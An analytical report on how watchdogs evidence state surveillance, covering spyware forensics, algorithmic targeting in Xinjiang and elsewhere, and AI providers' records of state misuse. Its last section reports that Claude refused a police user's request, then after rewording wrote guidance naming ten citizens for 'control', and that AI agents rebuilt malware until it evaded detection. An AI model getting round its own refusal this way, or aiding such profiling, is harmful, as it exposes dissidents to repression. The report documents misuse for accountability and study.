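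Officers installed NoviSpy by misusing tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite that unlock phones and copy their contents. Serbia's interior ministry had received the tools as a donation from Norway. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* describes the case of an environmental activist whose phone was opened using a "zero-day", a flaw the manufacturer didn't yet know about. Jordan's security services have also used Cellebrite products on civil society members' devices, according to a January 2026 investigation in Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society*. These tools require physical access to the phone, so the owner usually knows that something may have happened, whereas someone whose phone is infected remotely may never suspect it.

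### Recent cases

In August 2026 Apple sent spyware warnings to people in 110 countries, Vicens reported for Reuters in *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware* (2026). Twelve people in Serbia took their warnings to the SHARE Foundation. Its *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) reports 14 targets in total, including students, activists, an opposition member of parliament and a local councillor.

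The evidence is a confirmed infection for three of these 14 people and only a warning from Apple for the other eleven. Citizen Lab confirmed a Pegasus infection on one of the twelve phones, which belonged to a member of the student movement. SHARE treats the other eleven as "presumed infected" because of Apple's warnings, and The Record reported that researchers were still examining them. SHARE also found a new version of NoviSpy on two more phones.

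Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that all 14 people received Apple warnings. This is hard to reconcile with SHARE's count, because NoviSpy runs on Android phones. SHARE handled the cases directly, so its breakdown is probably correct.

Citizen Lab and Amnesty both checked SHARE's findings, which makes a simple mistake unlikely. This kind of peer review tests whether other experts interpret the traces the same way, but it can miss an error that all the laboratories share, such as a bad indicator. It also provides little evidence about who ordered an attack.

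One of the NoviSpy cases was discovered after a Serbian television channel, TV Informer, revealed the phone owner's private Viber messages during a live broadcast. This is unusual, because victims of spyware often can't point to a specific harm. The spyware is a likely source of the messages, but the other people in those conversations also had copies.

In September, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that where one threat appears there are often many more, according to European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026). In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that somebody had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. It also mentioned Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. He had received a warning from Apple,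 but the report did not confirm an infection.

NSO Group sells Pegasus only to states, and these targets were mostly critics or opponents of the Serbian government. That doesn't prove a Serbian agency was the customer, as the false trail to Greece shows, but the pattern is much stronger evidence than a single case would be. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) had already found Pegasus used against the country's civil society for the third time in two years. In the third case, two journalists received suspicious Viber messages from the same Serbian phone number. A foreign government could have sent them, but it would need a reason to spend years spying on Serbian activists and journalists.

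In an Italian case, Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) examined several Android phones whose owners WhatsApp had warned about Graphite, spyware made by Paragon. It found "clear indications" of spyware inside WhatsApp and other apps. Italy has acknowledged using Paragon's products. Citizen Lab also examined the iPhone of someone who worked closely with these targets. Apple had warned this person, but WhatsApp hadn't. The phone showed an attempted infection in June 2024 with a kind of spyware new to the researchers, so they described it as a related case.

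Researchers can also start with the spyware instead of a victim. Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (30 November 2026) described previously unknown spyware for Android and iPhones. The Italian association had traced a group of websites, most of them on the same server, whose names imitated phone companies such as Vodafone and TIM. The iPhone version was still in Apple's App Store when the researchers found it. They linked part of the infrastructure to Robco SpA, an Italian company not previously known to sell spyware.

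This is good evidence that the spyware exists and that somebody was trying to install it on Italians' phones, but much weaker evidence of repression. Police also use spyware in ordinary criminal investigations, and a fake Vodafone page doesn't show whether the target was a drug dealer or a journalist.

When someone opens a web page, advertisers often bid for the space in an automatic auction, which sends them information about the person's device. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how an Israeli company, Discover-Tech, used this system to help spyware firms profile millions of people and infect selected targets through adverts. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that spyware from the Israeli company Candiru infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera this way. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley,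 2026) reports that at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists were affected.

The same adverts appeared on the networks of dozens of government agencies and international organisations, including NATO. Smalley notes that the researchers didn't say how many officials' devices were compromised. An advert may have profiled a device without infecting it, so its appearance on a network doesn't show that any device there was infected.

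### Why a clean result doesn't prove a clean phone

Much of the evidence disappears over time because phones delete old log entries to save space. Android logs in particular may cover only a short period. The Serbian student's phone was infected between December 2025 and January 2026, but Apple didn't send a warning until August. Many people will have replaced or reset their phones in that time. Some traces last much longer. Citizen Lab found the 2022 infection of Kouloglou's phone more than three years later, but said there might have been other infections that the surviving data didn't show.

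Investigators can't read everything on a phone. Apple and Google block apps from reading each other's data or the core of the operating system, which protects users from spyware but also limits any app that searches for it. A backup contains only some of the phone's files, and some spyware runs mainly in the phone's working memory, which a restart clears. Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* argues that products such as Pegasus and Predator are designed to hide traces of their use so that nobody can audit them independently.

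Recent operating systems have made some evidence of spyware easier to find and some harder. iPhones keep a log of processes that were still running when the phone shut down, and researchers have found signs of Pegasus in it. Older versions of iOS added new entries to this log at each restart. The security company iVerify reported in October 2025 that iOS 26 overwrote the log instead, so updating and restarting a phone could erase evidence of an old infection. But updates also fix the flaws that spyware uses, so the safest course for a possible victim is to save a backup and a diagnostic file before updating.

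In May 2025 Google announced Intrusion Logging for Android 16, which makes some evidence last longer by storing encrypted security logs online, where spyware on the phone should be unable to alter them. Only the owner can unlock the logs for an investigator. But the feature is optional and doesn't record events from before the owner turned it on, so it will mostly help people who already think they are at risk.

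A clean result may be only weak evidence that a phone was never infected. Suppose, hypothetically, that Apple warns 100 people, of whom 90 have had infected phones, and a laboratory can detect 60% of infections. The laboratory will confirm 54 cases and find nothing on the other 46 phones, but 36 of those 46 were also infected. A clean result would therefore lower the chance of infection only from 90% to 78%. For someone who has received no warning and has no particular reason to worry, the chance was probably low to begin with, and a clean result would lower it further.

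### When indicators stop working

Laboratories share indicators so that others can search for the same spyware, but its operator can also read them and change the features that exposed it. Amnesty's Security Lab said the NoviSpy-like spyware found in 2026 had been newly built, with specific efforts to avoid detection by security experts. A search that used only the indicators from 2024 could have missed it.

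Some state-linked operators now use AI to replace tools once they are detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware until security products no longer recognised it. If replacing a tool takes hours instead of weeks, a shared indicator may be out of date before a small rights group downloads it. Groups with few technical staff will suffer most, because they depend on indicators that others compile. Larger laboratories can look for suspicious behaviour instead, such as an unknown process sending out a lot of data, but this takes more skill and produces more false alarms.

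Old indicators are still useful for detecting old infections, because an operator that rebuilds its spyware today can't change the logs in a backup the victim made last year. This is another reason for people at risk to keep regular backups, even if current tests find nothing in them.

Some laboratories keep their best indicators secret for a while. When Citizen Lab published its 2024 findings on the Russian- and Belarusian-speaking targets, it blacked out the email address that later turned up on Kouloglou's phone. This secrecy gives the operator less information about what to change, but it also prevents outside experts from fully checking the finding, and other laboratories may examine an infected phone without knowing what to look for.

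### Estimating how many victims nobody has found

Confirmed cases are a poor guide to the total, because a case is confirmed only if the victim notices something, contacts a laboratory and has a phone that still holds evidence. Capture–recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals, can roughly estimate the number of missing cases from how many names two lists of victims share.

As an illustration, suppose one laboratory has a list of 200 victims in a country and another has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The 30 shared names are 20% of the second list. If that list is a fair sample of all victims, then the first list must also contain about 20% of all victims. The total is therefore about 200 / 0.2 = 1,000, or in general

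N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

where

- N is the estimated number of victims;
- n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists;
- m is the number of people on both.

The two lists name 320 different people between them, so this estimate implies that about 680 victims are on neither list.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, which is almost certainly false for spyware. An activist in the capital who knows one digital-rights group probably knows others, and a laboratory that confirms an infection advises the victim's colleagues to get their phones checked. A trade unionist in a small town may never hear of any of these organisations. Lists that depend on company warnings also leave out people who don't use that company's products.

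If both laboratories find victims among the same groups of people, their lists share more names than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the country has 2,000 victims. Two independent lists of 200 and 150 would share about 15 names (200 × 150 / 2,000). If they share 30 because both laboratories work with the same activists, the estimate is 1,000 (200 × 150 / 30), half the true number.

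Other errors push the estimate up. Many victims ask to remain anonymous, as the Serbian student did, so two laboratories may not realise they have examined the same person. If they overlook 10 of the 30 matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Laboratories could compare coded identifiers without revealing names, but they would need to agree on a method. They would also have to keep confirmed infections separate from warnings, or the two lists would not be comparable.

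Statisticians who estimate war deaths often use three or more lists, which lets them correct for some of the links between lists. Even then, the method can't count people who had no chance of appearing on any list. For spyware, it is probably best to treat a two-list estimate as a minimum, as long as the laboratories have matched their cases carefully.

### Surveillance that leaves nothing on the phone

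Phone forensics works because spyware has to run on the phone. Much other surveillance uses data stored elsewhere. When Telenor gave its customers' traffic data to Myanmar's military, for example, the records came from the company's own systems, so an examination of the customers' phones would have found no trace of the transfer.

Forensic examination of a phone also cannot detect surveillance that relies on cameras or public posts. Amnesty International points to legal changes in Hungary that allow police to use facial recognition against people at Pride marches. Argentina has authorised AI, online patrols and predictive algorithms for policing. A person who leaves their phone at home can still be identified from a photograph, and police can read a public post without accessing the device it came from.

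Forensics can detect one kind of surveillance in the advertising case but mostly can't detect the other. Candiru's spyware had to run on the Al Jazeera journalists' devices, so it could leave evidence there. But Discover-Tech's system could build profiles of millions of people from information that advertising auctions send out every day. A phone sends much the same information when an ordinary advertiser is bidding, so examiners can't tell from its logs that a spyware firm was collecting it.

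Attackers can also get into an account without infecting the phone. The Russian group that Anthropic investigated linked its own computers to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations in bulk. The victims might have noticed an unfamiliar device in the app's settings, but a search for spyware on their phones could have found nothing.

Surveillance tools from Palantir and Babel Street have helped US authorities target pro-Palestinian protesters and others for deportation, according to Amnesty International. These tools can monitor social media and combine large amounts of data. A laboratory could examine a targeted protester's phone and correctly report that it had no spyware, but the protester would still not know how the authorities had chosen them.

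## Evidence that software selected the target

If a laboratory finds no spyware on a protester's phone, the authorities may still have used software to choose that person, or they may have relied on an informer, a neighbour's complaint or an officer's memory. To show that software made the choice, a watchdog needs evidence that a rule or score flagged that particular person and that officials acted because of the flag.

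Software can locate a person without having selected him as a target. If a metro camera in Moscow recognises a man on a watchlist, an officer may still have put him on that list after reading his posts. His arrest at the ticket barrier is therefore good evidence that facial recognition was used, but weak evidence that an algorithm identified him as a threat.

The fullest evidence that software selected targets comes from Xinjiang, where Human Rights Watch studied a police app and later a leaked list of detainees. Both date from 2017 and 2018, so they may not reflect what police there use today.

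### The rules in a police app

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data on Xinjiang's residents from checkpoints, cameras, officials' home visits and other sources, and sends officers instructions to investigate particular people. Officers receive these instructions and report back through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app early in 2018 and asked Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

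The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the police servers, so they never saw a real person's record. They rebuilt some of the app's screens and read the source code for others that would not load. A person who knew the app recognised it when they showed him the screens.

The app sent officers on "investigative missions" to people who had used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad too long, or had a phone, identity card or car that had gone "off-grid". Officers could also visit someone because a relative had a new phone number. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an officer had to find out why and pick a reason from a menu. Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, and in some situations whether they belonged to one of 36 "person types".

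Many of the rules seemed to be simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate", so outsiders could read them in the code. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which it called "largely a black box", and did not know how much that system used more sophisticated analysis.

The app also shows why code is weak evidence of use. It contained code for logging in with facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++, but that code did not work, and Face++ says it has no relationship with the IJOP. The app's code also described two suspects, but both were made-up examples.

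When the system "matched" someone at a checkpoint, the code listed three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The designers evidently expected matches to lead to arrests, but the code cannot show that a match led to any particular arrest.

Interviews from the organisation's earlier research fill part of this gap. A man it calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, some time after police had released him from detention. Police took him to a station and told him to stay out of public places, and an officer explained that "they update the list every day". Alim's account links a flag to a police action, but he didn't learn which rule had put him on the list, or whether an officer had typed in his name.

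Police searched another man's phone while he was visiting Xinjiang and found WhatsApp. Soon afterwards they sent him to a "political education" camp, according to his wife. His detention is consistent with the app's rule, which treated WhatsApp as suspicious. But officers found WhatsApp by looking through his phone, so they would not have needed software to select him.

### Names and reasons in the Aksu list

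In August 2020 Radio Free Asia gave Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees". It named more than 2,000 people from part of Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang whom the authorities had sent to camps. For each person it gave a detention date, a reason and the number of the batch in which the IJOP had picked them out. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes the list and the attempts to check it.

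Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as members of their immediate families. Of its nearly 200 identity numbers, two also appeared on an official court blacklist, about the same rate as in a similar leaked list. Researchers found 14 of the 27 Chinese phone numbers on WeChat, mostly in accounts that seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. They also searched a database of court verdicts for 20 people whose crimes the list mentioned and found none of them, though the database is far from complete. Together with the opinions of two outside experts, these checks make a forgery unlikely. The checks are less useful for establishing why police chose each person, which relatives abroad usually can't confirm.

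One entry is an exception. According to the list, the IJOP had flagged a woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries". The entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. When researchers rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said police had interrogated Ms. T around the listed detention date and had asked specifically about the sister because she lived abroad.

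This case includes a rule, a flagged person and an action. The app supports this account, since officers had instructions to investigate people "linked to those abroad". An informer might know that a woman has a sister in another country but would be unlikely to know how many seconds they spent on the phone.

Even here, officials evaluated each flagged person using other information as well before sending anyone to a camp. Human Rights Watch writes only that the IJOP "apparently flagged" the people on the list. The column of reasons seems to contain the officials' own explanations, which they could have written after the decision.

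An official who helped to run the system told the organisation in 2019 that local areas had arrest quotas, so officers began to detain people "randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. The official also said that officers sometimes dealt with an alert by asking a leading question ("You didn't go anywhere?") and recording that everything was fine. Some people therefore went to camps even though the system had not flagged them, and some whom it had flagged were not detained.

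The list can't show how much the software mattered overall, because it includes only people whom officials detained. Suppose officials detained 2,000 of the people the IJOP had flagged in the area. The list would be the same whether the IJOP had flagged 2,500 people or 40,000, but the software would have made most of the choices in the first case and officials would have made most of them in the second.

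Officials were willing to treat studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and being born after 1980 as grounds for detention. They cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the people listed, and about four in five of those were merely related to someone else under suspicion. No entry in this group included an allegation of violence or of a plan for it.

### What researchers have learned since

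Another leaked list, from Karakax county and dated around June 2019, covers the later decision of whether to keep a person in detention. It repeatedly mentions the IJOP, so officials apparently used the system both to choose detainees and to decide when to release them. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the company behind the IJOP also built one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). Many Hui Muslims live in Ningxia, but the document does not show whom the police there used it against.

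Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, report that cameras feeding the IJOP have used algorithms meant to recognise Uyghurs by their appearance. They also cite testimony that the system treated facial expressions and skin pores as signs of criminality. However, they describe the rules for deciding whom to detain as simple, and contrast them with the advanced technology that gathers the data.

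The method that worked on the 2017 app may not work on the DeepSeek language models that some Chinese police now use. If a language model reads a resident's file and flags them for police attention, the rule for selecting people may not appear in any line of code. A researcher who obtained the model and the police's instructions for it could still give it thousands of invented profiles and see which ones it picked. But those instructions might be harder to obtain than a phone app that thousands of officers carry.

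### An informer can leave the same pattern

A watchdog usually doesn't have the software or a list of its targets, and knows only some of the people police detained. It can still look for what those people have in common. Suppose police detain 50 people in a town of 10,000, and 40 of them (80%) had attended the same public meeting. Only 500 of the town's residents (5%) attended it.

Police detained 40 of the 500 people who attended the meeting (8%) and 10 of the 9,500 who did not (about 0.1%), so attendees were about 76 times as likely to be detained. If attendance had made no difference, two or three of the 50 detainees would have been at the meeting, and the chance of finding 40 or more is practically zero. The police almost certainly selected people for attending, or for something closely connected with it, such as membership of the group that organised the meeting.

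The police could have learned who was in the hall from software that collected the location of every phone there, or from an informer who recorded names. If a watchdog thought these explanations equally likely before it interviewed anyone, and each would lead to 40 in 50 equally often, it should still think them equally likely afterwards. Finding another hundred detainees with the same history wouldn't help it tell which explanation is right.

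The watchdog needs a fact that the two explanations predict differently. Suppose 300 of the 500 people at the meeting carried a working phone, and all 40 detainees were among them. An informer who paid no attention to phones would have picked about 24 phone carriers, and the chance of picking 40 is less than one in 700 million. This would point strongly to phone data, unless the people who left their phones at home had also taken care to avoid the informer. It still would not prove that an algorithm chose anyone, because an officer could have read the phone company's records by hand.

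Mistakes can be especially revealing. If police arrest a man who stayed at home but had lent his phone to a cousin who went to a protest, they were probably following the phone. The Aksu list includes a similar case, in which officials detained a person whose lost identity card had been used by someone else. An informer who knew both people would be less likely to confuse them.

The way a watchdog finds its cases can also create a pattern. Suppose police detained 200 people, 40 of whom attended the meeting, and the watchdog found its 50 cases through the meeting's organisers, who knew all 40 attendees but only 10 of the others. Attendees would make up 80% of the watchdog's cases but only 20% of all detainees. That is still well above 5%, but attendance would not explain most of the detentions.

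### Testimony about Lavender

The public evidence on Lavender, an Israeli military system, comes from people who said they had worked with it. Drawing on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the military had used it in Gaza to mark suspected militants for bombing. Wartime targeting has far worse consequences than a police visit, but both raise the question of whether software selected the victims.

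According to reporting summarised by Sania and colleagues, Lavender had an error margin of about 10% and was more likely to mark people who changed their phones and addresses every few months, as many people do during a war. Because they were under pressure to meet performance standards, analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on some targets, just long enough to check that the person was male.

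In a statement to the Guardian, the military denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's directives.

Both sides could be telling the truth about verification, because analysts can skip a check that their orders require. But they contradict each other about what Lavender does. One side describes a database that gathers intelligence about known militants, and the other describes a program that identifies people as probable militants. The public has no access to the scores or logs that would settle the matter.

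The officers' accounts are fairly strong evidence of a general practice, because several insiders described it and some of what they said reflects badly on themselves. But readers can't check what jobs they held, and all six accounts reached the public through the same reporting. The testimony also lacks an individual case with a name, a score and the strike that followed. The Aksu list, by contrast, has names and dates but little about how officials made their decisions.

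### Student visas in the United States

In March 2025, news organisations reported that the US government would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* mentions this "Catch and Revoke" programme as an example of governments analysing more data for immigration policing. The government revoked students' visas, and the programme's reported purpose suggests a rough rule for selecting them, but evidence that AI flagged any particular student is missing.

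Court testimony points to another method. In July 2025 Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case university teachers had brought against the government. He said his analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, many of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hostility to Israel. The analysts then wrote reports on some of the people listed.

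For students on that list, the people who ran a website apparently did much of the selecting. The analysts may still have used software to gather material on these students, perhaps the Palantir and Babel Street tools that Amnesty International has criticised. AI may also have picked out students who were not on the list. But a watchdog that relied only on the news reports would probably have credited AI with choices that people had made.

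Purchases can't settle whether software selected a particular target. *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, is paying for more automated surveillance at airports and for adapters that turn agents' phones into biometric scanners. None of these contracts identifies a person whom the equipment has flagged.

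### What intelligence agencies will disclose

Privacy International, a charity based in London, spent a year trying to find out how British intelligence agencies use AI. British law does not let the public obtain information from these agencies through freedom of information requests, so the charity turned to speeches by the heads of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, and MI6, the foreign intelligence agency, as it explained in November 2026 in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* It also looked at what police forces and other countries' agencies were doing, and "extrapolated".

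Leaked documents and procurement notices provided a little evidence. Privacy International found that the government had promised a national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technology that may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon Web Services would host data for the intelligence agencies. Large-scale AI surveillance requires money and data storage, but so does much other intelligence work.

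Privacy International concluded that the agencies can "likely" use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. "Likely" seems right for the broad claim, since the agencies' leaders have boasted about using AI. The details are much less certain, because an intelligence agency has different powers and targets from a police force and may have quite different tools. After a year's work, the charity could not identify a rule, a person whom software had flagged or an action that followed.

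An official with inside access can produce more evidence, but the public still depends on what that official can declassify. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is an unclassified summary of a review of AI that New Zealand's two intelligence agencies use or plan to use. Horsley is the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who examines these agencies. In the United States, National Security Agency officials have praised the agency's completed studies and plans for using AI in surveillance, but the agency has released none of them, even in redacted form, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group.

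Litigation can sometimes obtain facts that a written request cannot. On 19 November 2026 a British tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ordered the government to acknowledge whether it had issued secret orders to Apple. The government had reportedly told the company to weaken its encryption, according to Privacy International's *Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order to Apple*. The case did not concern algorithmic targeting, and campaigners already knew roughly what to ask about from press reports. A person whom an algorithm has put on a watchlist may not know that there is anything to challenge.

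### What a system's design cannot show

Watchdogs have documented many kinds of surveillance. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (October 2026) covers facial recognition at protests, the extraction of data from activists' and migrants' phones, spyware and social media monitoring, with examples from countries including Brazil, Britain, El Salvador, Sudan and Saudi Arabia. But somebody has normally chosen the target before police extract data from a phone or install spyware on it, so a long list of digital abuses may contain few cases in which software selected the target.

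Sania and colleagues tried to identify dangerous systems by their design. They compared six systems: the IJOP, Lavender, Moscow's Sfera facial recognition system, British police vans with facial recognition, Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, and SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam developed to detect welfare fraud. Using public documents, they followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looked for features that could help a government evade oversight or target a minority. They found such features in both democracies and autocracies, without a clear pattern by type of government.

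A system's features can help investigators decide whether to look into it, but they can't show what officials did with it. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck flagged welfare applications for investigation, and in tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often. Its design shared some of the worst features of the IJOP, the policing platform used in Xinjiang, but its purpose was to find fraud rather than political opponents, and the city abandoned it after evaluations showed that it performed badly. Police could use an ordinary number-plate camera, which seems less harmful, to list every car parked outside an opposition meeting.

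The comparison also can't show how often a risky design leads to repression. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English, which favours controversial ones, and they left the study of features that might prevent abuse to future work. To estimate the risk, they would need to include similar systems that nobody had misused.

The paper's evidence on actual use comes from other people's investigations, and details can change when they are retold. The paper says police used Sfera to identify 141 Moscow residents and detained them for taking part in protests. But the number matches OVD-Info's count of preventive detentions in 2022. If the two figures refer to the same detentions, police detained these people to keep them from protesting, and the paper is wrong to say it was for protests they had already joined.

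Police who search data from Flock's cameras must enter a reason, which should leave a record that an auditor can check. But investigators who reviewed these entries found that officers often wrote reasons too vague to show why they were looking for the car.

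## What AI and cloud companies see in their own records

An AI model can't help people unless they explain in some detail what they want, whereas police can enter a vague reason when they search a camera network. If the model is hosted, the company that runs it can keep and read users' requests. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, have caught apparent security officials and contractors this way and published some of the cases.

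### From a flagged account to a named institution

The provider of a hosted model can see the prompts users type, the files they upload, and the text or code the model produces. It also has account data, such as phone numbers, connection times and IP addresses. It usually can't see what users do with the output. For example, a user may ask for a program and then run it on a police server that the provider doesn't know about.

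An investigation may start with an automatic alert, research into a region or a tip from another company. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about similar activity on ChatGPT, Anthropic found a user mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people. For example, two Chinese operations connected to Claude through the same VPN server. By itself, this is weak evidence that the same people ran both, because a commercial VPN has many customers.

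Finding out whom the users work for is harder. Anthropic did so for three accounts used to prepare propaganda for Iranian state bodies. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users had registered with foreign phone numbers and hidden their location with VPNs. But they repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job, and some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer. Investigators checked the people involved against public sources and named three bodies, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry.

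A user drafting a ministry's routine paperwork has little reason to lie to a chatbot about their employer, although they could. Contractors also write documents for ministries, though, so a provider may be able to tell from a document's branding which government the work is for, but not whether the user works for that government directly.

The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers ten cases. In three of them, Anthropic links the users to Iran but not to any particular kind of institution. The table lists Anthropic's attributions for the other seven.

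| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |
| Chinese "public opinion monitoring" | A contractor with government clients | Medium |
| Recruiting informers on Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| Chinese religious-affairs dossiers | An intelligence operation aligned with the government | No level ("we believe") |
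| Chinese "stability maintenance" | Users linked to city police and state security | No level ("we believe") |
| Lakana 360 in Mali | A consultant working with the state intelligence service | No level ("likely") |
| Profiling of users in Iran and the Gulf | The company S2T, or somebody acting for it | No level |

The low confidence in the Syrian case is about whether the user was a contractor or a state employee. Anthropic does not qualify its statement that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government.

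### Building surveillance systems in Mali and Iran

In Mali, one consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and infer secret meetings. It also checks people against the national biometric registry.

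Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The warrant check is off by default in the part of Lakana 360 that writes a dossier on any phone number, and the system keeps data indefinitely.

The code is better evidence of capability than a tender, because it determines what the system does. The missing warrant check is also good evidence of intent. Anthropic says the customer deployed the platform, but on its own machines with a local model, so Anthropic couldn't see whose dossiers officers requested. Anthropic cites reports that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it doesn't connect Lakana 360 to any of those people.

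The two Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts. Both were building tools for Arman, a central system that keeps a file on each person. The file includes the person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". One unit, based in Qom, made software for collecting identities, including a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times app. The other had seven departments, and offices across the provinces. It gave Arman's source code to Claude to build a web interface for the system, and it used an analysis of 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

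The units shared no code or staff, so Anthropic had two separate sources for the existence of Arman. It also found evidence that the units carried out tasks for senior officials. Anthropic's high confidence that the units belonged to the security apparatus therefore seems reasonable.

The seven-department organisation claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Outsiders rarely get a figure like this, but the organisation may have exaggerated it to impress its superiors. It also covers the whole organisation's work, so it doesn't show how many of these people Claude helped to profile.

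Another Iran-linked user had Claude design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with equipment that picks up the identifiers of nearby phones. Police could use such a system to list the people at a meeting, including those who had left either their car or their phone at home. The same user also analysed the 244 members of a private Telegram group.

### Choosing people to control in China

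The Chinese cases contain more evidence about targets. A user whom Anthropic describes as a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", Chinese officials' term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user reworded the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The guidance assigned them to categories of control, such as stopping them on their way to petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive "talks", and closely monitoring their movements and messages.

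All of these measures are preventive repression, and purchase records almost never link them to named people. But the guidance doesn't prove that software selected the ten people. Their names may already have been in the material the user gave Claude, in which case Claude only sorted them. It also doesn't prove that police did anything to them, because the user could have been a student completing an exercise. A watchdog would have to trace the ten to find out, and Anthropic doesn't name them.

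Two other users in this group seem to have made Claude part of their daily work. A city's cyber police unit used it to search a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used it for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anyone thinking of joining the march might ask the same question, so the request is suspicious only because the same user was profiling overseas activists. The provider could see that profiling, but the march's organisers could not.

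In the religious-affairs case, one operator ran four lines of work that would normally need a team of analysts. Claude turned sources in several languages into Chinese-language dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong. Each dossier had to list the target's scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage. One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

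Anthropic's introduction to the chapter goes further, describing a unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeats the claim. If the claim is true, far fewer people are now able to leak the unit's work. The case study is good evidence that one person can now do a team's work. But it is much weaker evidence that an office has shrunk, because it leaves out how large the teams were, what happened to them and how Anthropic counted the investigations.

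The "public opinion monitoring" user had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and write briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out, which suggests that the readers were in government. The user could still have been a contractor, and Anthropic thinks with medium confidence that they were.

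In the Syrian case, Anthropic could see an operation against real people as it happened. The user had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels using other software. Claude searched the messages for people who might be vulnerable because of money problems or separation from their families. The user was particularly interested in people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could threaten those relatives.

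The user then tried to recruit people who might have access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army, offering to pay them for information. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian Arabic, which the user couldn't speak, and translated the replies. These conversations are direct evidence of how Claude was used and who was targeted, although Anthropic doesn't report that anybody agreed to inform. A lab that checks phones for spyware would probably have missed all of this, because the targets received only ordinary messages.

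### Matching an account to a leaked brochure

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, such as clerical, military or diaspora. The system turned the results into briefings in formal Arabic, written like government documents. Anthropic concluded that the work was done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company.

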